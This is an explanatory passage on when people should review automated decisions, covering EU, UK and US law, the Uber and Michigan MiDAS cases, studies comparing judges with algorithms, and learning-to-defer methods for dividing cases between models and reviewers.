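The main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. An automatic loan refusal normally qualifies, while a personalised advertisement normally does not. *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on contract or consent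 must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that permits automation must contain its own suitable safeguards.

If Dina lived in Europe, her bank could lawfully use an automated system to refuse her under one of these exceptions, but it would have to let her reach a person afterwards. She would also have to know she could ask. The news site PPC Land (2026) reports a survey by the Dutch regulator in which nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they had this right.

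When a bank's reviewer is meaningfully involved in a decision, it is no longer solely automated and falls outside Article 22, as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch regulator, confirms in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). The applicant then loses the article's right to a further human review. This is reasonable if a loan officer has properly considered her case. But if the officer has only clicked "confirm", the applicant has had neither a real review nor the right to ask for one. European regulators have tried to close this gap by announcing that companies cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", so the applicant's right to a review depends on what counts as meaningful involvement.

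The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would loosen Article 22. At present, a company that claims an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract has a weak case if its staff could reasonably have made the decision. Under the proposal, having staff who could make the decision would no longer prevent the company from automating it. The proposal would also turn the article from an individual right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate. It was still a proposal as of August 2026, according to PPC Land.

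The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most systems for assessing a person's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. According to the summary in *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), overseers should know the system's limits and their own tendency to trust it too much, and should be able to disregard, override or stop it where appropriate. These duties don't require a bank to have a person decide each loan.

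Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers both automatic decisions and those a person made based on the system's output, if the decision significantly affects someone who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A borrower whose case falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR because a loan officer was involved could therefore still ask for reasons. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

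Britain has already moved in the direction the Commission proposes. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, and the new rules came into force in February 2026. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* describes the change as a material relaxation. Unless a company uses especially sensitive data, such as health records, it no longer has to fit one of the three exceptions to automate a significant decision. It may do so if the people affected can make representations, ask for human intervention and challenge the result. The law also lets ministers define by regulation when human involvement counts as meaningful, so a future government could lower the standard without passing a new act.

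### American state law

Colorado's 2024 AI law, which legislators postponed before it took effect, originally offered an appeal against harmful automated decisions on matters such as loans, jobs and housing. The appeal had to allow for human review "if technically feasible". No appeal was required if it was not in the person's interest, for example because delay would endanger someone's life. The feasibility exception was narrow because a person can almost always read a file, so a company would struggle to show that review was technically impossible merely because it was expensive.

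California has gone further, but only for workers. SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. No other state has such a ban, according to the lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*. The act does not cover hiring, so it does not help rejected job applicants or Dina.

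An employer that relies primarily on an automated system must have a person corroborate the system's output. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that the reviewer may use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work and interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it against the worker. The employer must also tell the worker that it relied primarily on a system and that a person checked the output, and must describe the data on request.

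An earlier version of the bill was stricter. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, it required the reviewer to carry out an "independent investigation". It also covered deactivation, in which a platform locks a worker out of its app. CDF Labor Law mentions only discipline and dismissal in the bill as passed. A manager who is allowed to corroborate a productivity score with the data that produced it could easily repeat the system's mistake. If a faulty scanner recorded a worker as idle for an hour, a manager who checks the log will find the same idle hour.

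Enforcement is also fairly weak. A violation may bring a $500 civil penalty, and the law professor Robin Feldman, quoted in SmarterArticles, points out that workers cannot sue under the act themselves.

### The Uber decision

Penalties under the GDPR can be far larger. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber 824,990,000 euros for automated decisions about its drivers between 2018 and 2022. The case began in France, where 171 drivers complained through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

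Uber's software monitored how people drove and what passengers thought of them. If it detected possible fraud, it suspended the driver's account. Signs of fraud included unnecessary detours and accepting trips that the driver apparently didn't intend to complete, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Low ratings also led to suspension and, the regulator found, sometimes to permanent removal.

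The Dutch authority classed these as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that worked with it on the case. Nobody assessed the evidence before a driver lost access to the app. The effect was significant because drivers could not earn money without logging in. "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being," said Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about how it made the decisions.

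Uber called the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it reviewed these cases before removing anyone permanently, and that drivers could dispute a suspension. It denied ever automating a permanent removal, which contradicts the regulator's finding on low ratings. Even if Uber is right about permanent removals, the regulator's objection to the suspensions remains. A driver whose suspension is reviewed on the third day has already lost two days' income to a decision no person made.

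Uber also argued that few people were affected, since it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud and covers only one of the four or so years at issue. It also weakens any argument that human review would have cost too much, because one employee spending an hour on each case would have finished in less than a month. Suspected fraud is a harder problem for Uber, because there may be many more cases and a dishonest driver can keep overcharging passengers while the case awaits review.

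The fine equals about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, less than half the legal maximum of 4%. The authority says Uber has since stopped the practice. Uber has appealed and could succeed. PPC Land cites an analysis finding that courts had annulled, or companies were still contesting, close to 40% of the value of all announced GDPR fines.

The regulator found no reviewer at all, so it did not have to decide how much review would have been enough. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had come closer to that question in April 2023, when it ruled on drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had looked at those cases, but the court considered their involvement little more than symbolic. Later that year, a court ordered Uber to pay two drivers 584,000 euros in penalties, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of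 transparency in automated firing* (2023).

### What makes human involvement meaningful

The Dutch regulator's guidance, finalised in July 2025, describes what separates a real review from a symbolic one. It gives organisations practical advice but sets no pass mark. A May 2026 checklist from the EDPS (2026), the supervisor for the EU's own institutions, is similarly meant for self-assessment rather than formal tests of compliance.

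A reviewer first needs information. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens expects reviewers to consider all the relevant facts, including any the model did not have, and to contact the person affected if necessary. Reviewers should also understand broadly how the model reaches its results and how often it is wrong. They can learn very little from a risk score of 0.5 alone. If nobody in the organisation knows both the subject and the software well enough, several people may have to share the review.

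Independence is harder to secure, because people tend to hold on to the first number they see. A loan officer who opens Dina's file and reads "38%" will probably look for reasons to refuse her. The draft guidance suggests having reviewers decide some cases before they see the model's answer. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, reports that the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. The committee said the reviewer must know enough, and be independent enough, to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer needs the power to act on that view in the time available.

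Formal authority to overrule a system may have little effect in practice. When Polish employment offices introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into categories, a handbook told staff that the system would record every change they made. According to research cited by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a trainer warned them that the ministry would check and that they would have to explain themselves. They rarely overruled the system. Reviewers need to know that they won't be punished for disagreeing with a model, although their employer should still check the quality of their work.

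All of this takes time. The Dutch regulator names no minimum, because a proper review of a parking permit takes less time than one of a dismissal, but it warns that involvement becomes less meaningful as time runs short. A full review of Dina's application might look like this, with invented times:

| What the test requires | What the loan officer does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Reads the application and notes a provisional decision before seeing the score | 12 |
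| Understanding of the model | Checks what produced the 38% and whether the data are correct | 5 |
| All relevant facts | Asks Dina for payslips and a credit record from abroad, and reads them | 15 |
| Authority to change the outcome | Decides, records the reasons and corrects the system if necessary | 8 |

The review takes 40 minutes of the officer's time. At $60 an hour, that costs $40, the figure assumed earlier for the bank. An employee who confirmed each refusal in five seconds could get through 480 in the same time, and the experiments on courtroom decisions suggest that many members of the public would be satisfied with very little scrutiny. The request for documents is the only step that gives the officer facts the model never had, but a bank in a hurry would be tempted to drop it because it takes longest and keeps Dina waiting for days. A later section examines how heavy caseloads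 affect reviews like this.

Reviews under the Californian act could vary even more in length. The act appears to let a manager either just reread the data behind a productivity score, which may take minutes, or interview witnesses, which may take most of a day.

An organisation also has to check that its reviewers are doing their job. The simplest measure is how often they overrule the model. Digital Policy Alert's summary of the final guidance, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), lists override rates among the things to monitor. But a low rate, such as one refusal overturned in 200, may mean that the model is excellent or that the loan officers have stopped reading the files. The draft guidance suggests planting cases with deliberate errors among the real ones to see whether reviewers catch them. If the bank added one planted file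 to every ten real ones, the cost of each real review would rise from $40 to $44.

The British committee's standard has no legal force of its own. Its report, published on September 14, 2026, called for a dedicated AI law and a duty to tell people when AI is involved in decisions that significantly affect them. The government had two months to respond. The campaign group Privacy International reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed without any commitments.

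## The case for leaving decisions to the model

A proper review of Dina's application takes a loan officer 40 minutes and keeps her waiting for days. People who would leave such decisions to the model doubt that the review helps her enough to justify that time. They think an officer's decision is at least as arbitrary as a model's and often less accurate, so the bank would do better to spend the review money on improving the model.

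### Cost and delay

Some of the clearest figures on savings come from European benefit offices. *Digitalisation of social protection* (Dubois and Peroni, 2025), a report for the EU agency Eurofound, collects examples from the EU and Norway.

| Benefit | What changed | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child benefit, Poland | Yearly handling cost per application | 51 zloty (€12) | 6 zloty (€1) |
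| Family benefits, Estonia | Processing time | 2 working hours | 30 seconds |
| Sickness benefit, Norway | Share of decisions made automatically | 26% (2023) | 70% (December 2024) |

Norway's software checks, for example, whether someone has been ill beyond the period the employer must pay for and has earned enough to qualify. It passes unusual cases to a caseworker, and staff assess every refusal.

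These figures should be read with some caution. Dubois and Peroni warn that institutions reporting savings often have an interest in showing them, and may leave out costs such as scanning documents and cleaning data. Poland also moved its family benefits to the national social insurance institution when it automated them, which may explain part of the saving. And these systems mostly check facts against fixed rules, such as whether a sick worker earned enough to qualify. Predicting whether Dina will repay a loan is different, because nobody can look up the answer. The figures show that automation can be cheap and fast, but not that a predictive model would be right about her.

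Delay harms applicants even if the eventual decision is right. In Cyprus, officials took about 90 days to assess an application for minimum-income support in 2024, down from 120 the year before. People who qualify for this support have little to live on while they wait, and a payment three months later does not reverse an eviction. In France, applicants who claim disability benefits on paper often wait more than six months. Automation allowed Norway to pay unemployment benefit within a few days during the pandemic. Even a refusal is more useful if it comes early, because Dina could then try another bank.

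Human review delays everyone in the queue but helps only the people whose answers it corrects. If 10,000 applicants each wait an extra 30 days so that officers can correct 300 mistakes, applicants wait a total of 1,000 extra days for each correction. That may still be worthwhile if a mistake would deprive someone of a disability benefit for years, but probably not if it would delay a parking permit.

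The case for leaving decisions to the model is strongest for approvals. Norway's system quickly approves most eligible people and leaves refusals and unusual cases to caseworkers, so few people wait for a review that could not help them.

### People are inconsistent too

Courts that assign cases at random offer a good test of whether human decisions depend on who makes them. With enough cases, every judge receives a similar mix, so large differences in their rulings must come mainly from the judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point to extreme differences in asylum cases in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions. In a 2007 study they cite, Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared the rates at which American immigration judges granted asylum. In the Miami court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88%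 chance with another.

The same judge may also treat similar cases differently. Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue found in 2016 that American asylum judges were up to about three percentage points less likely to grant a claim if they had just granted the previous one. They seemed to expect good and bad cases to alternate, as a gambler expects red after a run of black. The study found the same pattern among loan officers, so Dina's chances could depend on which application the officer read before hers.

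This is the human counterpart of predictive multiplicity, because Dina's answer can depend on the officer who opens her file as well as the model the bank installs. The bank can run both models on every application and count the disagreements, but it seldom learns how often its officers would disagree, because only one of them reads each file. Approval rates do not reveal this either, since two officers who each approve half of their applicants could disagree about every applicant.

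Some variation reflects different values. A strict judge may jail more people because she worries more about crime than about jailing someone needlessly. But the bail study described below found that strict and lenient judges also ranked defendants' risk differently. Stricter judges jailed extra people from every level of predicted risk, including many whom the model rated as safe.

A human decision also does not guarantee the individual attention its supporters hope for. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment by Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton in which a rule using only two factors best predicted the bail decisions of about three-quarters of participants. Dhami later found similar results in the records of two British courts. In an older study, judges said they weighed many things when setting bail, such as a defendant's job and local ties, but they relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's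 recommendation.

### Who predicts better

The psychologist Paul Meehl started the modern debate with a book in 1954. He collected about 20 studies that compared clinicians' judgement with simple statistical formulas, on questions such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would break parole. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such comparisons and found that statistical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. The clinicians were clearly better in only a small minority of studies.

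Testing this on real decisions is harder because the decision affects what researchers can observe. A court learns whether a defendant misses a hearing only if a judge releases him. If a judge jails someone the model would have released, nobody finds out which decision was right. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Lenders have the same problem with the applicants they refuse.

Jailed defendants might not have behaved like released defendants with the same record if they had been released, because judges see things that aren't in the data. A man jailed for threatening a witness in the courtroom, for example, may well be more dangerous than his record suggests.

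In a 2018 study of bail in New York City, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found a way around much of the problem. The city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 20 miss their hearing, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 17 do. The researchers can start with the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour they know, and let a model choose ten to jail. If seven of those ten had missed their hearing, 13 of the remaining 80 did, compared with 17 of the strict judge's 80. The model would then have jailed as many people as the strict judge but prevented more missed hearings.

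Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that following their model could cut crime, which they measured mainly as failure to appear, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. Either gain could be achieved while also reducing racial disparities. The judges had particular trouble with high-risk defendants, and released those with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a risk of 48%. They tended to give too much weight to the current charge, so they often released dangerous people who had been arrested for something minor.

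The researchers also trained a model to predict what the judges would decide, rather than what defendants would do. Even this model reduced crime more than the judges did. It applied their general habits consistently, which suggests that many of the judges' mistakes came from inconsistency.

More recent work supports a narrower conclusion. Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the New York data in 2024 with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve, and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Letting a model decide the cases where judges made such mistakes improved the results. Whether the model should replace judges in every case depended on how one weighs needless jailing against missed hearings and crime.

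Other tools do worse. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared judges with the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American points score based on nine factors. The score made more mistakes than judges working alone, and more often wrongly classed people as likely to reoffend. Another 2025 study found that some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations and others did worse.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that people and algorithms are hard to compare and that the results are mixed. In laboratory studies, ordinary people sometimes predict reoffending as well as an algorithm does, but in the best-known example participants learned after each answer whether they were right, and judges rarely get feedback that quickly. Most of the tools courts use are older and simpler than Kleinberg's model, which he and his colleagues tested only in simulation. A review of six American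 pretrial tools found that, given one person who would go on to offend or miss court and one who would not, the tools rated the first as riskier between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A tool can be more accurate than an inconsistent judge without being very accurate, and a defendant may reasonably object to both.

### A right to a good decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considers whether governments owe people a human decision. He examines the main reasons for such a right and finds that none justifies a general right.

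The simplest argument for leaving decisions to a model is accuracy, if the model makes fewer errors than officials do. American courts promise a process that keeps errors at an acceptable level overall, not a correct decision for each person. Software can take account of personal circumstances, and officials also generalise from past cases, which weakens the argument that people need a human decision-maker to be treated as individuals.

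The wish to take part in a decision is harder to dismiss. Huq replies that even in criminal trials, the law mostly protects a defendant's choice of lawyer rather than any right to speak for its own sake. He admits he may not have a complete answer to those who believe a state's authority depends on letting people participate. He also shares the worry that automation gives more power to governments and large companies, but doubts that individuals acting separately could correct this by asking for a human reviewer.

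Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the model must not rely on flawed data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality, and people must be able to enforce these requirements in court. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up the aim as "better machines rather than their substitution with humans".

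Huq uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do. To a statistician, a model is calibrated if about 38% of the people it scores at 38% repay, and likewise for other scores. Both of the bank's models could pass that test even though one gives Dina 38% and the other 64%, because the test concerns groups of applicants. Huq's right would protect her from a badly built model, but on its own it would not settle which of two good models the bank should use.

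Another argument for leaving decisions to the model is that appeals to a person can do harm. *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, an essay in the online magazine Psyche, imagines an appeal system for school grades that mostly wealthy parents use. If their children deserved their low marks but reviewers give in, appeals increase the number of wrong grades. The essay concludes that a review should examine how well the whole system performs as well as individual complaints. This is a good reason to check a sample of the people who never appeal, but a weak reason to abolish appeals, since some complaints will reveal faults that a routine check would miss.

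Refusing to use a good model can also do harm. Huq cites Flint, Michigan, which had a machine-learning tool for finding dangerous water pipes. In 2018 the city dropped it under pressure from residents and went back to human judgement, which was far worse at finding the pipes.

### How Michigan accused 34,000 people

Michigan's unemployment agency, by contrast, trusted a bad system. The agency was badly short of money after the 2008 financial crisis, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). Auditors also thought it had missed millions of dollars in overpayments. In October 2013 it launched MiDAS, which handled claims and looked for fraud. The agency expected the software to let it cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff, according to Charette's *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*.

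One of MiDAS's errors was to spread people's earnings for a whole quarter evenly over the weeks, as Gilman (2026) explains in *Code and Consequences*. A man might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lose his job and truthfully report no income for the other eight. MiDAS would calculate that he had earned $500 every week and treat all eight reports as false.

The software then posted questions to his online account and gave him ten days to reply. It searched claims going back up to six years, so many people had stopped checking their accounts, and the agency did not write or call to alert them. If he missed the deadline, MiDAS ruled that he had committed fraud. The agency could demand the money back plus a 400% penalty and take it from his wages and tax refunds. He had 30 days to appeal, but most people found out only after that time had passed. The agency left more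 than 90% of calls to its helpline unanswered.

A later review covered the fraud findings made between October 2013 and September 2015.

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The software alone therefore made about 34,000 false accusations. The 93% error rate given in many accounts comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. The error rate was lower when staff were involved, though this may partly reflect a different mix of cases. Staff still got nearly half of these decisions wrong, so adding a person to a badly designed process was not enough to fix it.

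Michigan's experience also shows why reported savings can mislead. The agency's income from fraud cases rose from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year. Its accounts did not distinguish penalties paid by real fraudsters from those paid by innocent people who had missed the deadline. Some claimants lost their homes or went bankrupt. Any organisation that counts only its own spending can save money by making mistakes that nobody contests. In Norway, staff assess every refusal of sickness benefit, which guards against this because the check does not depend on the applicant complaining.

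A single system also repeats its mistakes. A caseworker who misunderstood how to calculate weekly income would harm the people in her own caseload, and her colleagues might notice that her results were unusual. MiDAS made the same error across the state for nearly two years. Defenders of automation can reply that a repeated error is easier to find and correct, since one software change fixes every later case, while retraining hundreds of caseworkers takes months. But this helps only if the organisation is willing to look for the error. By 2014, judges hearing appeals had repeatedly criticised the agency's evidence, yet it stopped using MiDAS in this way only in 2015, under pressure from the federal government and a lawsuit.

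In 2017 Michigan passed a law requiring human involvement in fraud findings and refunded $20.8 million. Some claimants had sued over the seizure of their wages and tax refunds without due process. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) announced an agreement in that case, and Carr reports that a court approved it in January 2024. About 3,000 people were to share $20 million, nearly nine years after the case began.

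MiDAS would have failed Huq's test because it used incomplete data and a faulty calculation. His argument also offers less support for using a model to find fraud, as MiDAS did. Huq mainly defends using models for predictions, such as whether a defendant will return to court, whereas a finding of fraud assigns blame for something a person has already done. He accepts that general statistics are a poor basis for punishment meant to deter people. If the state punishes claimants because people with similar records often cheat, honesty does not protect them, so they have less reason to be honest.

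### Predicting the wrong thing

A model can predict its target accurately and still be a poor guide to the decision. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, but MiDAS looked for mismatched numbers, so it could not distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. Risk tools in criminal justice usually predict whether someone will be arrested or convicted again. That depends partly on where the police patrol, so a person in a heavily policed district may be more likely to be arrested than someone elsewhere who behaves the same way. Missed hearings are a better target because the court records them itself.

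Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too heavily on what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision. For instance, a judge passing sentence normally considers how serious the crime was and what punishment it deserves. A score for the risk of reoffending measures neither, so a court that simply followed the score would be deciding a different question from the one it is legally required to decide.

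This objection is weaker for Dina's loan, because the bank mainly wants to know whether she will repay, and it eventually learns this about everyone it lends to. Huq accepts the objection for some other decisions. He would not use a model where nothing measures what matters well, as may be true of a teacher's contribution to her pupils, or where the decision requires moral judgement.

Sometimes a legislature states a model's purpose clearly enough to test whether the model serves it. Virginia introduced a risk score in 2003 to help judges keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) estimated that if judges had always followed its recommendations, fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have risen slightly. Their estimate assumes that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released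 people with the same score, so it is still subject to the selective labels problem. If it is roughly right, following the score would have achieved what the legislature wanted, though a state that cared only about reducing crime would have judged the same result a failure.

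## The case for sending only the unclear cases to people

People who favour sending only the unclear cases to a person accept that review is slow and that reviewers make mistakes, so they would use an officer's time only where review improves the decision enough to justify it. Those cases are hard to identify, because a person cannot always help with the ones where the model's confidence is lowest.

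### When a review is worth its cost

C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in papers published in 1957 and 1970. The 1957 paper was about machines that read printed characters and can reject a character instead of guessing. Chow studied the resulting trade-off between errors and rejections, as Mao explains in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025). If each rejection carries a fixed loss, the machine should reject a character whenever the expected loss from guessing is higher.

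When a rejected case goes to a person, the loss from rejecting it is no longer fixed, because the person may also get it wrong. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, suggest counting the reviewer's errors and adding the cost of the review. The system should then defer a case if the model's expected loss (the chance of a wrong decision multiplied by the harm it does) is greater than the reviewer's expected loss plus the cost of the review.

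Suppose a loan officer gets 15% of cases wrong, and the bank would pay $800 to avoid one wrong decision. The bank's $40 review then costs as much as 0.05 of an error. Sending a case to the officer is therefore equivalent to 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 errors, so the bank should do it whenever the model's chance of error exceeds 0.20.

| Case | Loss if the model decides | Loss if the officer decides | Who should decide | Saved by deferring |
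|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.20 | Model | – |
| B | 0.10 | 0.20 | Model | – |
| C | 0.22 | 0.20 | Officer | 0.02 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.20 | Officer | 0.15 |
| E | 0.45 | 0.20 | Officer | 0.25 |

If the model decides all five cases, the expected number of errors is 1.14. Sending all five to the officer reduces it to 1.00, and sending only C, D and E reduces it to 0.72. Reviewing case C saves only 0.02 of an error, or $16.

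Higher stakes lower the threshold only slightly. If a wrong decision cost $8,000, a $40 review would equal 0.005 of the cost of an error, and the threshold would be 0.155. The threshold can never fall below 0.15, because the officer makes more mistakes than the model below that point. Lower stakes change the threshold much more. If a wrong decision about a parking permit costs $100, the same review equals 0.40 of the cost of an error, and the threshold is 0.55. A model that picks the more likely of two answers should be wrong at most half the time, so no permit application would ever go to a person.

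To apply the rule to Dina, the bank has to turn her score into a chance of error. If Model 1's 38% is right, refusing her has a 38% chance of being a mistake. With a threshold of 0.20, the bank would send everyone who scores between 20% and 80% to a reviewer, including six of the eight applicants in the earlier table. At that rate, reviews would cost the bank more than automation saves, although fewer mistakes might make up the difference.

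The result also depends on whose losses the bank counts. If the bank wrongly refuses Dina, it loses the profit on one loan, but she may have to go without a car she needs for work. A bank that counts only its own losses will review too few refusals.

Chow's rule uses a single probability, so the bank would not see from it that another good model would give Dina 64%. The bank could average the scores of several models before applying the rule, as a later section explains.

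### Why uncertainty alone is the wrong test

A fixed error rate of 15% implies that the officer finds every case equally hard. Gita scores 49%, so the model is almost as unsure as it can be, and the rule would put her near the front of the queue for review. But her repayment may depend on her employer's future, which an officer cannot predict either. If officers are also wrong about 49% of people like her, a review raises the expected loss from 0.49 to 0.54.

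Dina's refusal is less likely to be a mistake, at 38%, but an officer can ask her for more documents. If officers with these documents get such cases wrong 15% of the time, reviewing her application prevents an average of 0.18 errors. The bank should review Dina's application and leave Gita's to the model, even though the model's decision on Gita is less certain.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) give a medical example in *Predict Responsibly*. A model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, may do badly on tumours without pigment and pass them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising these tumours, the model should decide even when it is uncertain. For illnesses the doctor knows well, the model should defer more often than its uncertainty alone would suggest.

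Some fairly confident predictions therefore deserve a review. Suppose a fraud model is wrong on 10% of payments of a certain kind, usually because of a misplaced comma, and a human reviewer is wrong on only 1% of them. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and a review as a loss of 0.05, the expected loss with a review is 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06, which is less than the 0.10 without one.

A reviewer's average error rate can also be misleading under selective deferral, where reviewers see only the cases the model finds hard. Officers who get 15% of all applications wrong will probably do worse on those.

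### Learning where people do better

Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, which trains a system to predict whether it or a human reviewer will make the better decision in each case. They proved that the older approach, which applies a fixed penalty whenever the model declines to decide, is the special case in which the reviewer's expected loss is the same for every case. They also assumed that the reviewer may know things the model does not, as an officer does after reading Dina's payslips.

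Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag developed a widely used version in 2020. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes how it works. The system treats "defer" as one more answer, so the bank's model would score three options: approve, refuse and defer. For each past application, training raises the score of the correct decision, and it also raises the score of "defer", but only if the officer decided correctly. Once trained, the system picks the highest-scoring option. Ideally, it defers when the officer's chance of being right is at least as high as the model's.

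Mozannar and Sontag proved that their training method leads to this ideal division of cases under suitable conditions, including a flexible enough model. According to Mao, the method can miss a perfect division when the family of models is more limited, even if such a division exists. Training the model and the deferral rule together also avoids relying on a threshold on the model's confidence, which Corinna Cortes, Giulia DeSalvo and Mehryar Mohri argued in 2016 is generally not the best rule unless the model is already as good as any model could be.

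The same approach works with several reviewers. Mao and colleagues treat each reviewer as a separate option with its own error rate and fee. A bank could then send a routine application to a junior officer and an unusual business loan to a more expensive specialist.

All these methods need training cases that include the details of the case, the correct answer and what the person decided. Dina's bank has few such records. Its officers have never decided most of the applications that the model handles, and the bank does not know whether the people it refused would have repaid. Madras and colleagues suggest collecting decisions from many people, since different decision-makers tend to make similar mistakes. But they found real data so hard to obtain that they simulated the human decisions in their own experiments.

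The bank could collect some of this data by asking officers to decide 500 randomly chosen applications without seeing the scores. At $40 each, this would cost $20,000. To learn about repayment as well, the bank would have to lend to some people it would normally turn away.

### When reviewers can take only some of the cases

The example so far assumes that the bank can buy as many reviews as it wants for $40 each. In practice, its officers have limited time, and it cannot quickly hire more. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) shows how to divide cases between people and models when each can take only a fixed share.

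Their solution assigns each person or model a penalty for using its capacity. Each case goes to whoever has the highest expected accuracy after subtracting that penalty. The penalty measures how much accuracy the bank would gain if that person or model could take slightly more cases.

With one model and one officer, this means ranking cases by how much more accurate the officer is. If the officer is wrong 15% of the time on all five cases in the earlier example, the ranking looks like this:

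| Case | Model's accuracy | Officer's accuracy | Officer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| A | 0.98 | 0.85 | −0.13 |

If the officer has time for only one case, it should be E. Any threshold between 0.20 and 0.30 gives this result, because it sends E to the officer and keeps D with the model. In theory, with many cases, the range narrows to a single threshold, equal to the officer's advantage on the last case there is time to review.

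The bank can use the price to decide whether to pay for more capacity. A second review would go to case D and avoid 0.20 of an error, which is worth $160 at $800 an error. An hour's overtime costs $100, so the bank should pay for it to review D but not to review C, where the gain is $56.

The same ranking applies if the model is better than people on every case but a law or policy requires people to decide some of them. People should then get the cases where the model's advantage is smallest.

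In practice the bank does not know these accuracies in advance and has to decide each application as it arrives. Wu and colleagues' method learns from results how accurate each person or model is on different kinds of case. It also keeps a running count of how far each has exceeded its share of the work, and is less likely to send the next case to those with higher counts.

The researchers compared the method with random assignment on eight tasks, keeping workloads the same. The method reduced the error rate in every task, by 0.6 to 10.7 percentage points. The results for five of the tasks appear here as ranges because the researchers tried several versions of the method and several ways of dividing the work.

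| Task | Accuracy of the two decision-makers | Fall in error rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Will a bank customer open a savings deposit? | 91% and 53% | 4.8 to 10.7 |
| Will a credit card customer default? | 82% and 67% | 1.3 to 4.4 |
| Will a driver accept a coupon? | 72% and 57% | 0.6 to 1.8 |
| Does a tissue image show a tumour? | 69% and 69% | 4.3 to 8.0 |
| What does a noisy photograph show? | 77% and 86% | 1.3 to 4.2 |

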